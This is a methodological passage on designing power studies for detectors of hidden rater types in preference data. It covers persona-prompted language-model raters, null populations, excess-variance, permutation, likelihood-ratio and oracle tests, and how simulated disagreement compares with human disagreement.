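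The result shows that people imitating a persona mostly agree with a model imitating it. This is useful to an experimenter because it means the model responds to the description much as a human reader would. It isn't evidence about people who have the persona's traits, since the participants did not need to have them. If participants and GPT-4 share the stereotype that older people want simple answers, they will agree but may both be wrong. The same limit applies to *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), where six annotators judged which of two responses to a coding prompt better served a described persona.

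People can also audit the intended labels. In *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a language model write everyday dilemmas with two to five options and label each option with one side of a preference, such as risk-taking or risk-averse. Human annotators checked 200 dilemmas and confirmed over 98% of the labels. But they saw each label before judging it, which makes agreement easier, so asking them to sort unlabelled options would be a harder test. Either audit would check only what the options mean, not whether a model prompted to be risk-averse will choose the risk-averse ones.

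### Assigned persona and effective type

The assigned persona is the description in the prompt. The effective type is the set of choice probabilities that the description produces on a given set of pairs. Two personas with different ages, jobs and politics have the same effective type if they produce the same choice probabilities on those pairs, so a detector that assigns them to one type is correct.

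Wang and colleagues measured how large the gap can be in three small open models. They told each model which side of a preference to follow, described that side, and counted how often the model picked an option on it. A model that ignored the instruction would make the same choices whichever side it was told to follow, so its rates for the two sides would add up to 100%. The amount above 100% measures how far opposite instructions move the model's choices. The last column gives the same measure after they fine-tuned each model on examples of both sides.

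| Model | Follows one side | Follows the opposite side | Shift from prompt alone | Shift after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.3% | 63.5% | 12 points | 70 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.9% | 74.1% | 32 points | 50 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3% | 55.5% | 4 points | 78 points |

With Llama-3.1-8B, opposite instructions moved the choice by only 4 points on average. This figure is net of shifts in the wrong direction, and any invalid answers would make it too low. Even so, an experimenter who created "risk-taking" and "risk-averse" raters this way might blame a detector for missing a difference that was very small. Fine-tuning produced much larger differences, but it defines each type by its training examples. Larger and newer models may follow such prompts better, but the experimenter still has to measure the shift for the model in use.

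The effect of a persona prompt also depends on the task. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) cites research in which persona prompts had only a limited effect on how models labelled outside texts, but explained a sizeable share of the variation in the models' own survey answers. Choosing between two chatbot responses is closer to labelling outside texts. Models given different personas can therefore answer a questionnaire differently but still make the same choices when they rate responses.

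The choice of response pairs also affects whether the types can be told apart. If one response gets a date wrong and the other gets it right, most personas will probably pick the correct one, and the types will look identical even if their descriptions are very different.

### Checks to run before a power study

The experimenter can measure effective types with one set of shared pairs and a few comparisons. The figures below are invented for illustration.

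| Comparison on the same pairs | Choices that differ |
|---|---|
| Persona A, asked twice with the same prompt | 10% |
| Persona A, original and reworded description | 14% |
| Persona A and no persona | 16% |
| Persona A and persona B | 18% |

The model changes 10% of its choices even when nothing in the prompt has changed (first row), so the persona accounts for only part of the 16% in the third row.

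The same subtraction gives the persistent disagreement. If personas A and B have equal shares and are equally consistent, the average τ over the pairs is the rate at which they differ from each other minus the rate at which each differs from itself, which here is 0.18 − 0.10 = 0.08. A population split between the two wordings of persona A would have an average τ of 0.14 − 0.10 = 0.04, although both wordings describe the same person. Incidental wording could therefore account for as much as half of the planted difference.

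Small samples are too noisy for such comparisons. If the two measurements are independent, the 4-point gap between the first two rows has a standard error of about 3 points with 200 pairs and about 1 point with 2,000.

#### Repeats

Repeated judgements should come from separate calls to the model, so that the earlier answer is not in the prompt, and should vary the order of the two responses. Some models almost always give the same answer to the same prompt. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, found that when Llama-3.3-70B answered survey questions as a persona, it gave a single answer a probability above 0.999 in 88% of cases. Such a model will appear almost perfectly consistent when asked twice in the same way, even if swapping the responses would reverse its choice. If the program assigns each rater a fixed order, a preference for the response shown first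 will look like a stable difference between raters.

#### Removing one attribute

PERSONA tests how much each attribute changes a persona's choices. For each attribute, Castricato and colleagues created 40 short personas with three other attributes, then added the attribute under test to a copy of each. Both versions judged answers to the same 20 questions. The researchers measured agreement between the two versions with kappa, where a low value means that the attribute changed many choices. They concluded that no single attribute dominated.

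An experimenter who plants two types differing only in religion or only in age may therefore get a small effect. The effect could be even smaller in a full profile, where the attribute appears alongside more than thirty others. When models summarised a full profile before answering a question, they often left out age and lifestyle.

Interpreting a kappa from this analysis requires a baseline from repeated runs of the same persona. If a persona agrees with itself at a kappa of 0.8 across repeats, then a kappa of 0.8 after adding an attribute is no evidence that the attribute had an influence.

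The same design can supply planted raters. The experimenter writes 50 profiles and makes two versions of each, identical except for the planted attribute, so no other attribute can explain a difference between the two groups. However, raters within each group still differ in their other attributes, so a detector may correctly report more than two types. To create a population with exactly two types, the experimenter should write one profile per type and give all raters of that type the same prompt.

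#### A second base model

Running the same personas on a second language model tests whether the differences between their ratings come from the persona descriptions. If personas A and B disagree on the same pairs under both models, the descriptions are the likely cause. If the pattern changes completely, the original differences were probably due in large part to the first model.

If half the raters in a population run on one base model and half on another, the base model is also hidden context, and a detector may find it instead of the planted types. Running every persona on both models avoids confusing the base model with the planted types.

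#### A null population of equivalent personas

Persona raters need two null populations. In the first, every rater receives the same prompt and answers in separate calls, so τ is zero.

In the second null population, the raters receive differently worded descriptions of the same person. One prompt might describe "a nurse of 45 who likes brief replies" and another "someone who works in nursing, is 45 and prefers short answers". If the wording consistently changes the model's choices, a detector that reports types has found a real but unintended difference among the simulated raters. Suppose a detector reports types in 5% of datasets from the first null population, 40% from the second and 60% from the planted one. Quoting 60% as the detector's power to find differences in values would be misleading, because personas that differ only in wording produce a report two-thirds as often.

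Lutz and colleagues offer some guidance on which prompt changes are harmless. They tested nine prompt formats, each with two wordings, on five open models. Each format addressed the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), described somebody in the third person or presented the facts as an interview, and conveyed identity by a name, a description or a list of categories. In the models' self-descriptions, rewording a format did not significantly change how unevenly words typical of a group appeared across groups, but switching from direct address to an interview significantly reduced that unevenness in all five models.

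Personas may affect a model's choices between responses differently from its self-descriptions. Still, the safest design uses one prompt format for all types, because *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) warns that small variations in a prompt can greatly change the output. Names are a poor substitute for descriptions, since Lutz and colleagues found that models sometimes took surnames associated with Black Americans to belong to people living in France.

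### Personas built from survey answers

A persona assembled from separate traits may combine them in ways that are rare among people. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, instead based each simulated rater on one respondent to the Integrated Values Survey, which has answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. They selected 100 respondents in each of 20 countries and kept 41 groups of questions about how people ought to behave or what is worth pursuing. Each rater's views on family, work and religion therefore occur together as they did in that respondent's answers.

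For each respondent and group of questions, a language model received the person's demographic details and answers. It wrote five situations in which the person might ask a chatbot for advice, each with one response that fitted the answers and one that went against them. A second prompt expanded both responses to a natural length. As in PERSONA, the way each pair is constructed determines its label, and respondents do not share pairs, so tests for types need cross-labelling.

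The prompts also pose a problem for detection, because many of them give the reward model information about the rater that is supposed to be hidden. Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 examples by hand and found that 98% were faithful to the survey answers, but 78% mentioned explicit demographic details. In one, the user says that she has spent her whole life in a village in Matabeleland North, Zimbabwe. An experimenter could avoid the problem by discarding the generated prompts, using each respondent's survey answers to describe a persona rater, and having all the raters judge the same neutral pairs.

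Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether the generated text preserved differences between respondents. A classifier identified which of five countries a respondent came from with 89.4% accuracy using the survey answers and 78.0% using the generated responses, compared with 20% by chance. The spread of respondents within each country also looked similar before and after generation. However, the researchers had divided all distances in each dataset by that dataset's average distance, so the comparison would have looked the same even if generation had moved every respondent halfway towards a common centre. It is therefore evidence that generation preserved the relative pattern of differences, but it can't show whether generation preserved their size, which a power study depends on.

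In one direct comparison, survey answers were a better source than invented personas for matching a country's average values, at least for India. Agarwal and colleagues used the same two-stage process to generate data for India from PersonaHub, a large collection of synthetic personas. They fine-tuned copies of a small Llama model on about 5,000 examples from each source and compared the models' values with India's scores in GLOBE, a separate study of culture in 62 societies. The average error fell by 7.0% with PersonaHub and by 18.1% with PLURAL. A planted population also needs the right differences between raters, which an average does not measure.

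Accurate descriptions of different people can still produce raters who are too similar. Models fine-tuned for five countries kept only about 18% of the distance between those countries' GLOBE profiles. Telling a model that had not been fine-tuned which country the user came from reduced the error by only 1.4% to 6.3%, and none of these reductions was statistically significant.

### Adding inconsistency on purpose

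Persona raters can also be too consistent with themselves. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found this while building *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator for methods that train chatbots on feedback. GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, about the same as the 66% agreement between humans. But its labels varied less than human labels, and this could change the results of training. It particularly affected over-optimisation, in which further training raises a chatbot's reward-model score without improving its responses.

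To imitate differences between people, they created 13 simulated annotators by varying the language model, prompt format, example judgements and number of comparisons per request. To imitate inconsistency within a person, they reversed 25% of the labels at random. Labels from this pool cost $6 per thousand in 2023, so the 40,000 cross-labels suggested earlier would cost $240 at that price.

The 13 annotators differ in stable ways, so a detector given their identifiers could find several types, even though Dubois and colleagues did not give the annotators different values. Such a pool is therefore a demanding null population for a detector meant to find differences in values, like the population of reworded personas.

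Randomly reversing labels weakens planted types, as the scripted Mistake teacher's errors did. Reversing a share *f* of labels multiplies τ by (1 − 2*f*)², so reversing 25% of them reduces τ to a quarter of its original value.

Reversals can also make a population with only one type look realistic. Two raters who would otherwise always make the same choice agree 62.5% of the time when each has 25% of their labels reversed at random. This is close to the 66% that Dubois and colleagues report for humans, even though the simulated raters have identical preferences. Matching the human agreement rate therefore does not show that simulated raters differ by the right amount.

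The program must randomly decide whether to reverse the label each time a rater sees a pair. If it decides once and reuses the result for repeats, the errors become stable differences between raters. On a pair where everybody would otherwise pick *a*, 75% of raters would then always pick *a* and 25% would always pick *b*. This gives τ = 0.75 in a population meant to be null.

PERSONA and PLURAL, both later than AlpacaFarm, always label the tailored response as preferred and add no reversals. An experimenter can choose how to add noise when collecting new labels from their personas. Reversing a fixed share of labels at random is simple, but it treats obvious and difficult choices alike. If the language model reports probabilities, the experimenter can instead convert each one to log-odds, divide by a constant and convert back. With a constant of 5, a probability of 99.9% becomes 80%, and one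 of 73% becomes 55%. Reversing 25% of labels would change the same two probabilities to 75% and 62%.

Rescaling helps only if the model's probabilities reflect how difficult a choice is. For a model as certain as Llama-3.3-70B was in the survey test, most pairs may receive almost the same extreme probability. The experimenter can test this by swapping the order of the responses and rewording the persona. If the model's choices change no more often on the pairs where it is less certain than on the others, its probabilities are a poor guide to difficulty, and uniform reversals should work almost as well as rescaling.

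## Measuring false alarms and detection power

A power study runs a detector on many simulated datasets and counts how often it reports different rater types. Detectors usually compute a score for each dataset and report different types when the score passes a threshold. The experimenter has to choose the threshold before counting, based on what the detector is supposed to find and what counts as finding nothing.

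### The procedure

The experimenter first writes down the claim that a positive report would support, because different claims need different null populations. If some raters are careless but all share the same tastes, a report of types is a false alarm for the claim "raters value length differently" but correct for the claim "raters differ in some stable way."

A null can also be too easy to reject. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences over AI-generated graphic designs, tests its ratings against raters who rank at random. This suits its purpose of checking that the ratings contain any preference signal. But raters who all shared one taste would also differ from random raters, so rejecting this null is not evidence of several types.

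With the claim and the null settled, the study has five steps:

1. Generate many null datasets, run the detector on each, and set the threshold at the score that only 5% of them exceed.
2. Generate fresh null datasets and count the reports at this threshold. Repeat the count on other plausible null populations, such as one with careless raters.
3. Generate datasets from a grid of populations that vary in type shares, effect size, number of raters and labels per rater.
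4. Plot the share of datasets with a report against the effect size, with one curve for each design.
5. Run an oracle test, which receives the planted types, on the same datasets and plot its curve alongside.

If step 2 produces 20% false alarms on careless raters, the experimenter can raise the threshold until the rate falls to 5% for them too, or narrow the claim to exclude them. Leaving the threshold unchanged makes the power figures hard to use. Morris and colleagues warn that power should be interpreted cautiously when a test does not control its false-alarm rate.

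The grid varies the quantities known to matter in similar problems. *Statistical power of likelihood ratio and Wald tests in latent class models* examines models that sort people into hidden classes by their answers to several questions. It covers tests of whether a covariate predicts class membership, not tests of how many classes exist. These tests had more power when there were more people, more questions, a stronger link between class and answers, and more equal class sizes.

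Combining four type shares, five effect sizes, three numbers of raters and three numbers of labels gives 180 populations. At 1,000 datasets each, the detector has to run 180,000 times. That is easy for a test that adds up counts but impractical for one that trains a reward model each time, so a slow detector may be tested on only a few populations. The effect sizes should always include zero, where every power curve should start at the false-alarm rate.

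### A worked example with excess variance

The simplest test for rater-linked data checks whether raters' totals vary more than expected by chance. The example below is a calculation from the binomial distribution, not a published experiment.

Suppose every comparison sets a longer response against a shorter one. One type of rater picks the longer response with probability 0.6, the other with probability 0.4, and each rater is equally likely to belong to either type. The budget is 1,000 labels in all, split evenly between raters who give *m* labels each. If X is the number of times a rater picks the longer response, and *p* is the rate for all raters pooled, the test statistic is:

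Q = Σ (X − *mp*)² / (*mp*(1 − *p*))

The sum runs over raters. In a one-type population with *p* = 0.5, each rater's count has a variance of 0.25*m*, so each rater adds about 1 to Q. With two types, the raters' own probabilities have a variance of 0.01, and the variance of a count rises to 0.25*m* + 0.01*m*(*m* − 1). Dividing by 0.25*m* gives the expected inflation of Q:

inflation = 1 + 0.04(*m* − 1)

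With one label per rater, there is no inflation. Q then always equals the number of raters, whatever the raters are like, because a single yes-or-no answer gives no spread within each rater to compare with the spread between raters.

When each rater gives few labels, simulated null datasets give a more accurate threshold for Q than the textbook chi-square distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of squared normal variables. With 500 raters and 2 labels each, the chi-square threshold for 5% false alarms is 552, but only about 1% of null datasets exceed it. This is because a count out of 2 can only be 0, 1 or 2, so Q varies less than a chi-square variable does. The simulated threshold is about 536, and using it raises power from about 7% to about 23%.

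| Raters × labels each | Inflation of Q | False alarms at the chi-square threshold | Power at the simulated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 500 × 2 | 1.04 | 1% | 23% |
| 100 × 10 | 1.36 | 4% | 77% |
| 20 × 50 | 2.96 | 5% | 99% |
| 4 × 250 | 10.96 | 5% | 88% |

All five designs use the same number of labels. Going from 500 raters with 2 labels each to 20 raters with 50 labels each raises power from 23% to 99%, because 2 labels are too few to show a rater's tendency. With 2 labels per rater, the study would need about 3,900 raters and 7,700 labels to reach 80% power.

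#### The cost of few raters

Power falls again in the last row of the table, where all four raters belong to the same type in 12.5% of datasets, leaving no difference to detect.

Rare types cause this problem much sooner. A type with a 5% share is missing from 36% of samples of 20 raters, but from only 0.6% of samples of 100. With 20 raters, no test at the 5% level can therefore have more than about 66% power against such a type, however many labels each rater gives. The best design for two equal types is poor at finding a small minority, so an experimenter who does not know the shares should probably prefer something like 100 raters with 10 labels each to 20 raters with 50 each.

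A positive result from only 20 raters shows that those raters differ, but the share of each type in the wider population remains very uncertain.

#### When nobody knows the axis

The example gives the test a large advantage, because the analyst already suspects that length matters and defines X to measure it. Preference data usually record only whether the rater picked the first or the second response, and a careful experimenter randomises which response appears first. An analyst who doesn't suspect length might let X count choices of the first response instead. A rater who likes long responses picks the first one with probability 0.6 when it is longer and 0.4 when it is shorter, which averages to 0.5. The other type also averages 0.5, so the two types' counts have the same distribution, and Q reports types only at its false-alarm rate.

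An analyst can test several axes, such as length, politeness and number of caveats. Testing 20 independent axes at the 5% level produces at least one false alarm in 64% of null datasets. To keep that rate at 5%, the threshold has to be based on the largest of the 20 scores in each simulated null dataset.

Even when the axis is known, a high Q doesn't identify the cause either, because careless raters also raise Q. If half the raters pick the longer response 70% of the time and the other half choose at random, the inflation is 1 + 0.042(*m* − 1), almost the same as for the two planted types.

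### Shuffling rater identities

Analysts can shuffle identifiers among the raters who judged the same pair to set a detection threshold, as well as to count false alarms. In this permutation test, the analyst recomputes the test statistic after each shuffle and concludes that raters differ if the original value is among the largest 5%.

The method needs several raters for each pair and several pairs for each rater. A pair with only one label has nothing to shuffle. The method also assumes that each rater judges a pair only once. If a rater judged a pair twice and repeated the first answer from memory, shuffling would separate the two matching answers.

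Shuffling labels within pairs works better than the chi-square threshold when the rate of choosing the longer response varies from pair to pair. Suppose all raters judge the same pairs, and everybody picks the longer response 90% of the time on half of them and 10% of the time on the rest. The pooled rate is 50%, so the formula for Q uses a variance of 0.25 per label, but the true variance is 0.09. Q is then about a third of its expected size, and the test could miss a real difference between raters. Shuffling reproduces the smaller variance and so gives the right threshold.

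The shuffled statistic can be Q or one that requires no axis. For example, the analyst can count how often any two raters agree on the pairs they share and measure how much these agreement rates vary. Types add to this variation because raters of the same type agree more often than raters of different types. The difference is small in the worked example, where the rates are 52% and 48%. If 20 raters all judge the same 50 pairs, giving 1,000 labels, this test has a power of roughly 20%, compared with 99% for Q with the axis known.

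The shuffle test's null hypothesis is that raters are interchangeable, so the test responds to any stable difference between them, including carelessness or a habit of picking the first response. Its false-alarm rate is therefore reliable for the claim that raters differ in some way, but not for the claim that they have different values.

### Likelihood-ratio tests for the number of types

An analyst can fit one model with a single type of rater and another with two, then measure how much better the second fits the data, instead of looking for excess variance. The likelihood ratio statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood between the two fits. For most models, it follows a chi-square distribution under the null, with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter.

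That rule does not hold for mixtures of types. A two-type model is equivalent to a one-type model if the second type's share is zero, whatever that type's preferences are, or if both types have the same preferences, whatever their shares are. The standard theory requires the null to correspond to a single, ordinary point in the model's parameter space, but here it corresponds to a set of points, some at the edge of the allowed range. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022), a review of such cases, reports that mixtures, including binomial ones, require a number of conditions to keep the statistic's limiting distribution from diverging.

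With two labels per rater, the standard chi-square threshold gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.7% instead of the intended 5%. The two-type model has three parameters (a share and two probabilities) and the single-type model has one, so the standard threshold is the one for two extra parameters, 5.99. But in about half of null datasets, the raters' counts vary no more than one type predicts, so adding a second type doesn't improve the fit and the statistic is zero. In the other half, the statistic behaves like a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom. The correct 5% threshold is therefore 2.71. With one label per rater, the two models always fit equally well, so the statistic is zero in every dataset.

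Two labels per rater are also too few to estimate how common the types are or how far apart they are, although the test can detect that there is more than one type. The shares of raters who pick the longer response 0, 1 or 2 times add up to 1, so the analyst has only two independent numbers to estimate three parameters.

#### Thresholds from a parametric bootstrap

*Model Selection for Mixture Models* (2018) credits McLachlan with a way round the missing theory, proposed in 1987 for mixtures of normal distributions. The parametric bootstrap creates null datasets from the data at hand:

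1. Fit the one-type and two-type models to the observed data and compute the likelihood ratio statistic.
2. Simulate a new dataset of the same size from the fitted one-type model.
3. Fit both models to the simulated dataset and compute the statistic again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of simulated statistics that exceed the observed one.

If this test rejects one type, the analyst can then compare two types with three, as *An Overview of Mixture Models* (2008) describes. That overview also warns that a good approximation isn't guaranteed, and it cites a known case in which a bootstrap of this kind fails. The later *Testing for Homogeneity in Mixture Models* (2013) proves that bootstrap thresholds for likelihood ratio tests in mixtures converge to the correct ones in large samples. *Testing the Order of Multivariate Normal Mixture Models* (2019) proves a similar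 result for one multivariate normal component against two. Neither proof covers reward models built on neural networks, so an experimenter working with text should still check the false-alarm rate by simulation.

The bootstrap treats estimates from the whole observed dataset as the truth, which biases the p-value and is one reason to check the false alarm rate. A more practical reason is that the bootstrap relies on every assumption of the one-type model, so raters of a single type can still look like several types if their noise follows a different distribution from the one the model assumes.

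A power study with 1,000 simulated datasets, 200 bootstrap samples for each and two models per sample requires fitting 400,000 models. Computing one threshold from the known null population and applying it to every dataset would save time. This is harmless for Q, whose null distribution hardly depends on the pooled rate. But if a test's threshold depends on unknown parameters, the shortcut uses information that no analyst has, so the study should include the bootstrap as part of the method under test.

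### DPL r² with a simulated null

DPL's r² has no standard distribution, and earlier sections showed that noise alone can lower it as much as different types of rater would. The experimenter can still use it as a test by simulating a null distribution. This means keeping the real prompts and responses, replacing the labels with choices by one type of rater with realistic noise, training DPL on them in the same way, and recording r². After many such runs, a dataset counts as containing hidden context if its r² is lower than 95% of the simulated values.

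Since every run trains a reward model, the experimenter may be able to do only 19 null runs. Reporting types when r² is lower than all 19 null values gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%, averaged over all possible sets of 19. The rate for any particular set could easily be 1% or 10%, so power estimates based on that threshold are rough at best.

The choice of noise matters even more, because if the simulated raters are too consistent, the real ones will look divided by comparison. But if the null population matches the real data's choice rate on every pair, the test has no power, because anonymous choices reveal only the mean preference. A DPL test can therefore show only that the data are more divided than a particular single-type model predicts, not that there are several types.

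| Test | Data needed | Source of the threshold | Also responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess variance, Q | Rater identifiers, 2 or more labels each, a known axis | Simulated null | Careless raters |
| Shuffled identities | Rater identifiers, several raters per pair and pairs per rater | Shuffles of the data | Any stable habit |
| Likelihood ratio | Rater identifiers, 2 or more labels each, a model of choice | Parametric bootstrap | A wrong model of choice |
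| DPL r² | Anonymous comparisons | Retraining on one-type labels | Ordinary noise |

### Oracle tests

A detector may have low power because the method is poor or because the data hold too little information for any method. An oracle test helps separate these explanations because it is given the raters' types and only has to check whether those types choose differently.

In the worked example, the oracle can compare how often each type picks the longer response. Each type supplies about 500 labels, so the difference of 0.2 between the two rates has a standard error of 0.031. The oracle detects this difference almost every time, both at 500 × 2, where Q has 23% power, and at 1,000 × 1, where Q has none. Both designs have enough labels to detect the difference when the raters' types are known, but Q has little or no power because it is computed without the types.

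That oracle knows the axis as well as the types. Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, developed a test that can serve as an oracle without an axis. It takes comparisons from two known groups and asks whether their choice probabilities differ on any pairs, in any direction. If each group gives *k* labels on a pair, and X and Y count the labels for *a* in the two groups, the pair contributes:

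[*k*(X² − X + Y² − Y) − 2(*k* − 1)XY] / (2*k*(*k* − 1))

If the groups pick *a* with probabilities *p* and *q*, this statistic has an expected value of *k*(*p* − *q*)²/2. The expected value is zero when *p* = *q*, and differences in opposite directions on different pairs add up instead of cancelling. To set the threshold, the test pools the labels on each pair and randomly reassigns them to the two groups, keeping the group sizes fixed.

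The formula needs *k* to be at least 2. Rastogi and colleagues prove that with at most one label per pair from each group, and no assumptions about how preferences on different pairs relate, no test can reliably detect whether the groups differ. A single disagreement on a pair could mean that the groups differ or that everyone is undecided. An experimenter who wants this oracle therefore needs several raters of each type to judge the same pairs.

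When 20 raters judge the same 50 pairs in the worked example, each type gives about 10 labels per pair. This oracle then has roughly 90% power, compared with roughly 20% for the agreement test on the same data. That leaves plenty of room for a better detector when the analyst has no axis.

Reassigning single labels assumes that the labels within a group are independent. That holds for planted types whose members are identical, but not for personas that share a planted attribute and differ in everything else. Rastogi and colleagues faced a similar problem because comparisons taken from one person's ranking depend on each other, so they reassigned whole rankings. For personas, the equivalent is to reassign whole raters between the groups.

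In their simulations, they fixed one group at 50% on every pair, set the other group a fixed distance away, and ran the test 400 times at each setting with a threshold from 5,000 permutations. The theory predicted that the number of labels needed per pair would be inversely proportional to the number of items and to the square of the distance between the groups. When they rescaled sample size by this rule and plotted power against it, the curves for different settings nearly coincided. An experimenter who finds such a rule for a detector can predict its power at settings that weren't simulated.

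Rastogi and colleagues also plotted power curves from human data. In a survey of sushi preferences, 5,000 people ranked the same 10 kinds and gave their gender, age group and region. The researchers repeatedly drew small samples from two groups, such as people above and below 30, and counted how often the test detected a difference. It detected differences for every demographic division. These results give a realistic scale for how much known groups of people differ. However, demographic groups are not necessarily types, and detecting differences without the group labels would be harder.

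### What research on annotators adds

Much of the evidence on how many annotators a study needs comes from the related problem of comparing AI systems, where differences between raters are a nuisance. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, had 60 people judge summaries written by different systems. They fitted a statistical model to the ratings and used it to simulate new studies in which all the systems were equally good, but each rater still had personal favourites. With 100 documents, three judgements per summary and only three raters in total, standard tests found a difference between the systems in about 40% of the simulated studies, compared with the nominal rate of 5%. The tests treated hundreds of judgements as independent, although they all reflected the tastes of the same three people.

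Those simulations contain a kind of planted population, and they show how strongly stable tastes can appear in the data when each person gives many labels. This is a reason to recruit more raters when comparing systems. Steen and Markert found that power also dropped sharply when few raters took part and the analysis accounted for their differences. A study that looks for types needs to detect those differences, so it benefits from many labels per rater, as long as the sample is still large enough to contain every type.

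*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) reports how three raters scored the outputs of eight systems on 290 items. The raters favoured different systems, and these differences were far too large to be due to chance. But when the analysis treated the raters as a sample from a wider population, the difference between the systems was no longer significant (p = 0.76). The data are strong evidence that these three people disagree in a stable way, but they provide almost no evidence about how common each view is. A sample of three would miss a type that makes up a fifth of the population about half the time.

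The two aims also conflict over which raters should see the same items. For comparing systems on a fixed budget, Steen and Markert found it better to give every rater separate documents than to have several raters judge the same ones. But shuffling identities and using the oracle of Rastogi and colleagues both require several raters to judge the same pairs. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) gives different advice even for comparing models. It simulates the variation in responses to each item and concludes that collecting as many as 100 responses per item on fewer items could make results more reproducible. An experimenter studying types can't take the split between raters, pairs and labels from any of these papers, and has to choose it by simulation with the detector being tested.

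### How many simulated datasets

A false-alarm rate or power figure from a simulation is itself an estimate. If the true rate is *p* and the experimenter simulates R independent datasets, the standard error is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/R)

Estimating a false-alarm rate of 5% with a standard error of half a percentage point takes 1,900 datasets. With 500, the standard error is about 1 point, so the estimate for a test with a true rate of 5% could easily come out at 3% or 7%. For power, the standard error is largest when power is 50%, where it is 1.1 points with 1,900 datasets and 2.5 points with 400.

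Researchers often don't justify the number of repetitions in a simulation study. Morris and colleagues reviewed a year of these studies in a medical statistics journal and found that 500 and 1,000 repetitions were common choices, but only four of the 87 studies that stated the number justified it. Using a finite number of repetitions leaves random error in the estimated rates. The threshold has the same kind of error because it also comes from a finite number of null datasets. The procedure therefore measures false alarms on new null datasets, where a threshold that is off by chance will produce too many or too few.

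Comparisons between detectors are more precise if all of them run on the same simulated datasets, because an unusual dataset then affects them all. Two further precautions from Morris and colleagues matter for the tests above:

- Bootstrap and permutation tests draw random numbers of their own, and some software resets the random seed each time it runs them. The simulated datasets may then be nearly identical without anyone noticing.
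- Fitting a two-type model sometimes fails. The experimenter should record each failure and report how many there were, since failures are unlikely to be random and dropping them can distort the power figure.

#### Reusing costly persona labels

Scripted raters produce new datasets for almost nothing, but each label from a persona rater costs money. At the $6 per thousand that Dubois and colleagues paid, 1,900 datasets of 1,000 labels would cost $11,400 for a single population. The experimenter can instead collect one pool of labels and draw many datasets from it. For example, 100 personas could each judge the same 400 pairs for $240. Each dataset would contain the labels from 20 of those personas on 50 of those pairs.

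Sampling must keep each persona's labels together. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled DICES, a dataset in which 123 people all rated the safety of the same 350 conversations, both by drawing whole raters and by drawing raters afresh for each conversation. In a comparison of two simulated models based on 5,000 ratings, drawing afresh cut the p-value from 0.045 to 0.019, which made the evidence look stronger than it was. The damage would be worse in a study of types, because drawing personas afresh for each pair breaks the link between a persona's choices, just as shuffling identities does, and turns a planted population into a null one.

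Pandita and colleagues drew raters with replacement, so one person could appear several times in a sample. This is common practice for estimating uncertainty, but it is risky here because a detector may well report the duplicates as types. A draw of 100 from a pool of 100 contains only about 63 distinct personas, and the duplicates agree with their originals on every pair they both rate. Drawing without replacement avoids this, as long as the pool is several times larger than each dataset.

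The null population, in which all raters have identical prompts, needs its own pool. Because these raters are interchangeable, the experimenter can also create more null datasets by shuffling their labels within each pair.

Redrawing from the pool does not add new personas or pairs. The formula for the standard error covers only the random variation between draws from the same pool, so it can give a precision of 1 point when a different set of 100 personas would have changed the power by 10. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, calling repeated sampling from a small pool a poor substitute for a large set of annotators. The problem is worst for rare types. A type with a 5% share has five personas in the pool, and if one of them has an unusually strong effect on the model's choices, it will raise the estimated power in every dataset that includes it. An experimenter can roughly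 estimate this error by splitting the pool into two halves with different personas and pairs, and estimating power separately in each.

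## How simulated disagreement differs from human disagreement

A statistical power estimate from a simulation applies to raters who differ in the ways the experimenter chose. People may vary more within each group, contradict themselves more often, or disagree about other things. Each of these differences would make the estimate too high or too low for human data. Most of the evidence on how simulated and human disagreement differ comes from survey research that compares the answers of persona-prompted models with those of real respondents. Only a few studies compare preference labels.

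### What a match on averages leaves open

Simulated answers can come close to human ones. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) describes one of the best results, by Maier and colleagues. They had language models react to product ideas in free text, then converted the text into ratings. Across 57 surveys with 9,300 human responses, the method ranked products by purchase intent at about 90% of the reliability that people reach when they answer twice. The distribution of ratings was also realistic.

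Scripted raters have also done well. Metcalf and colleagues trained simulated robots to stand, walk and run, using either scripted or crowd labels. Until the last round of feedback, the robots earned almost the same reward with both kinds of label, even though the labels had matched on only 58% to 75% of the pairs in the first round, depending on the task. After the last round, the robots with human feedback fell behind.

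Digital twins, which are personas built from one real person's data, allow a stricter test because each twin's answers can be compared with that person's. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reviews two earlier tests with encouraging results. Both report relative accuracy, which is the twin's accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduce their own earlier answers. Twins built from two-hour interviews with over 1,000 people reached 85% on a large US survey, and twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions reached 88% on other questions.

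Peng and colleagues then ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on the second set of twins and the people they simulate. In the table, accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between a twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. Correlation measures whether people who give higher answers to a question have twins who also give higher answers.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
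|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (the model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

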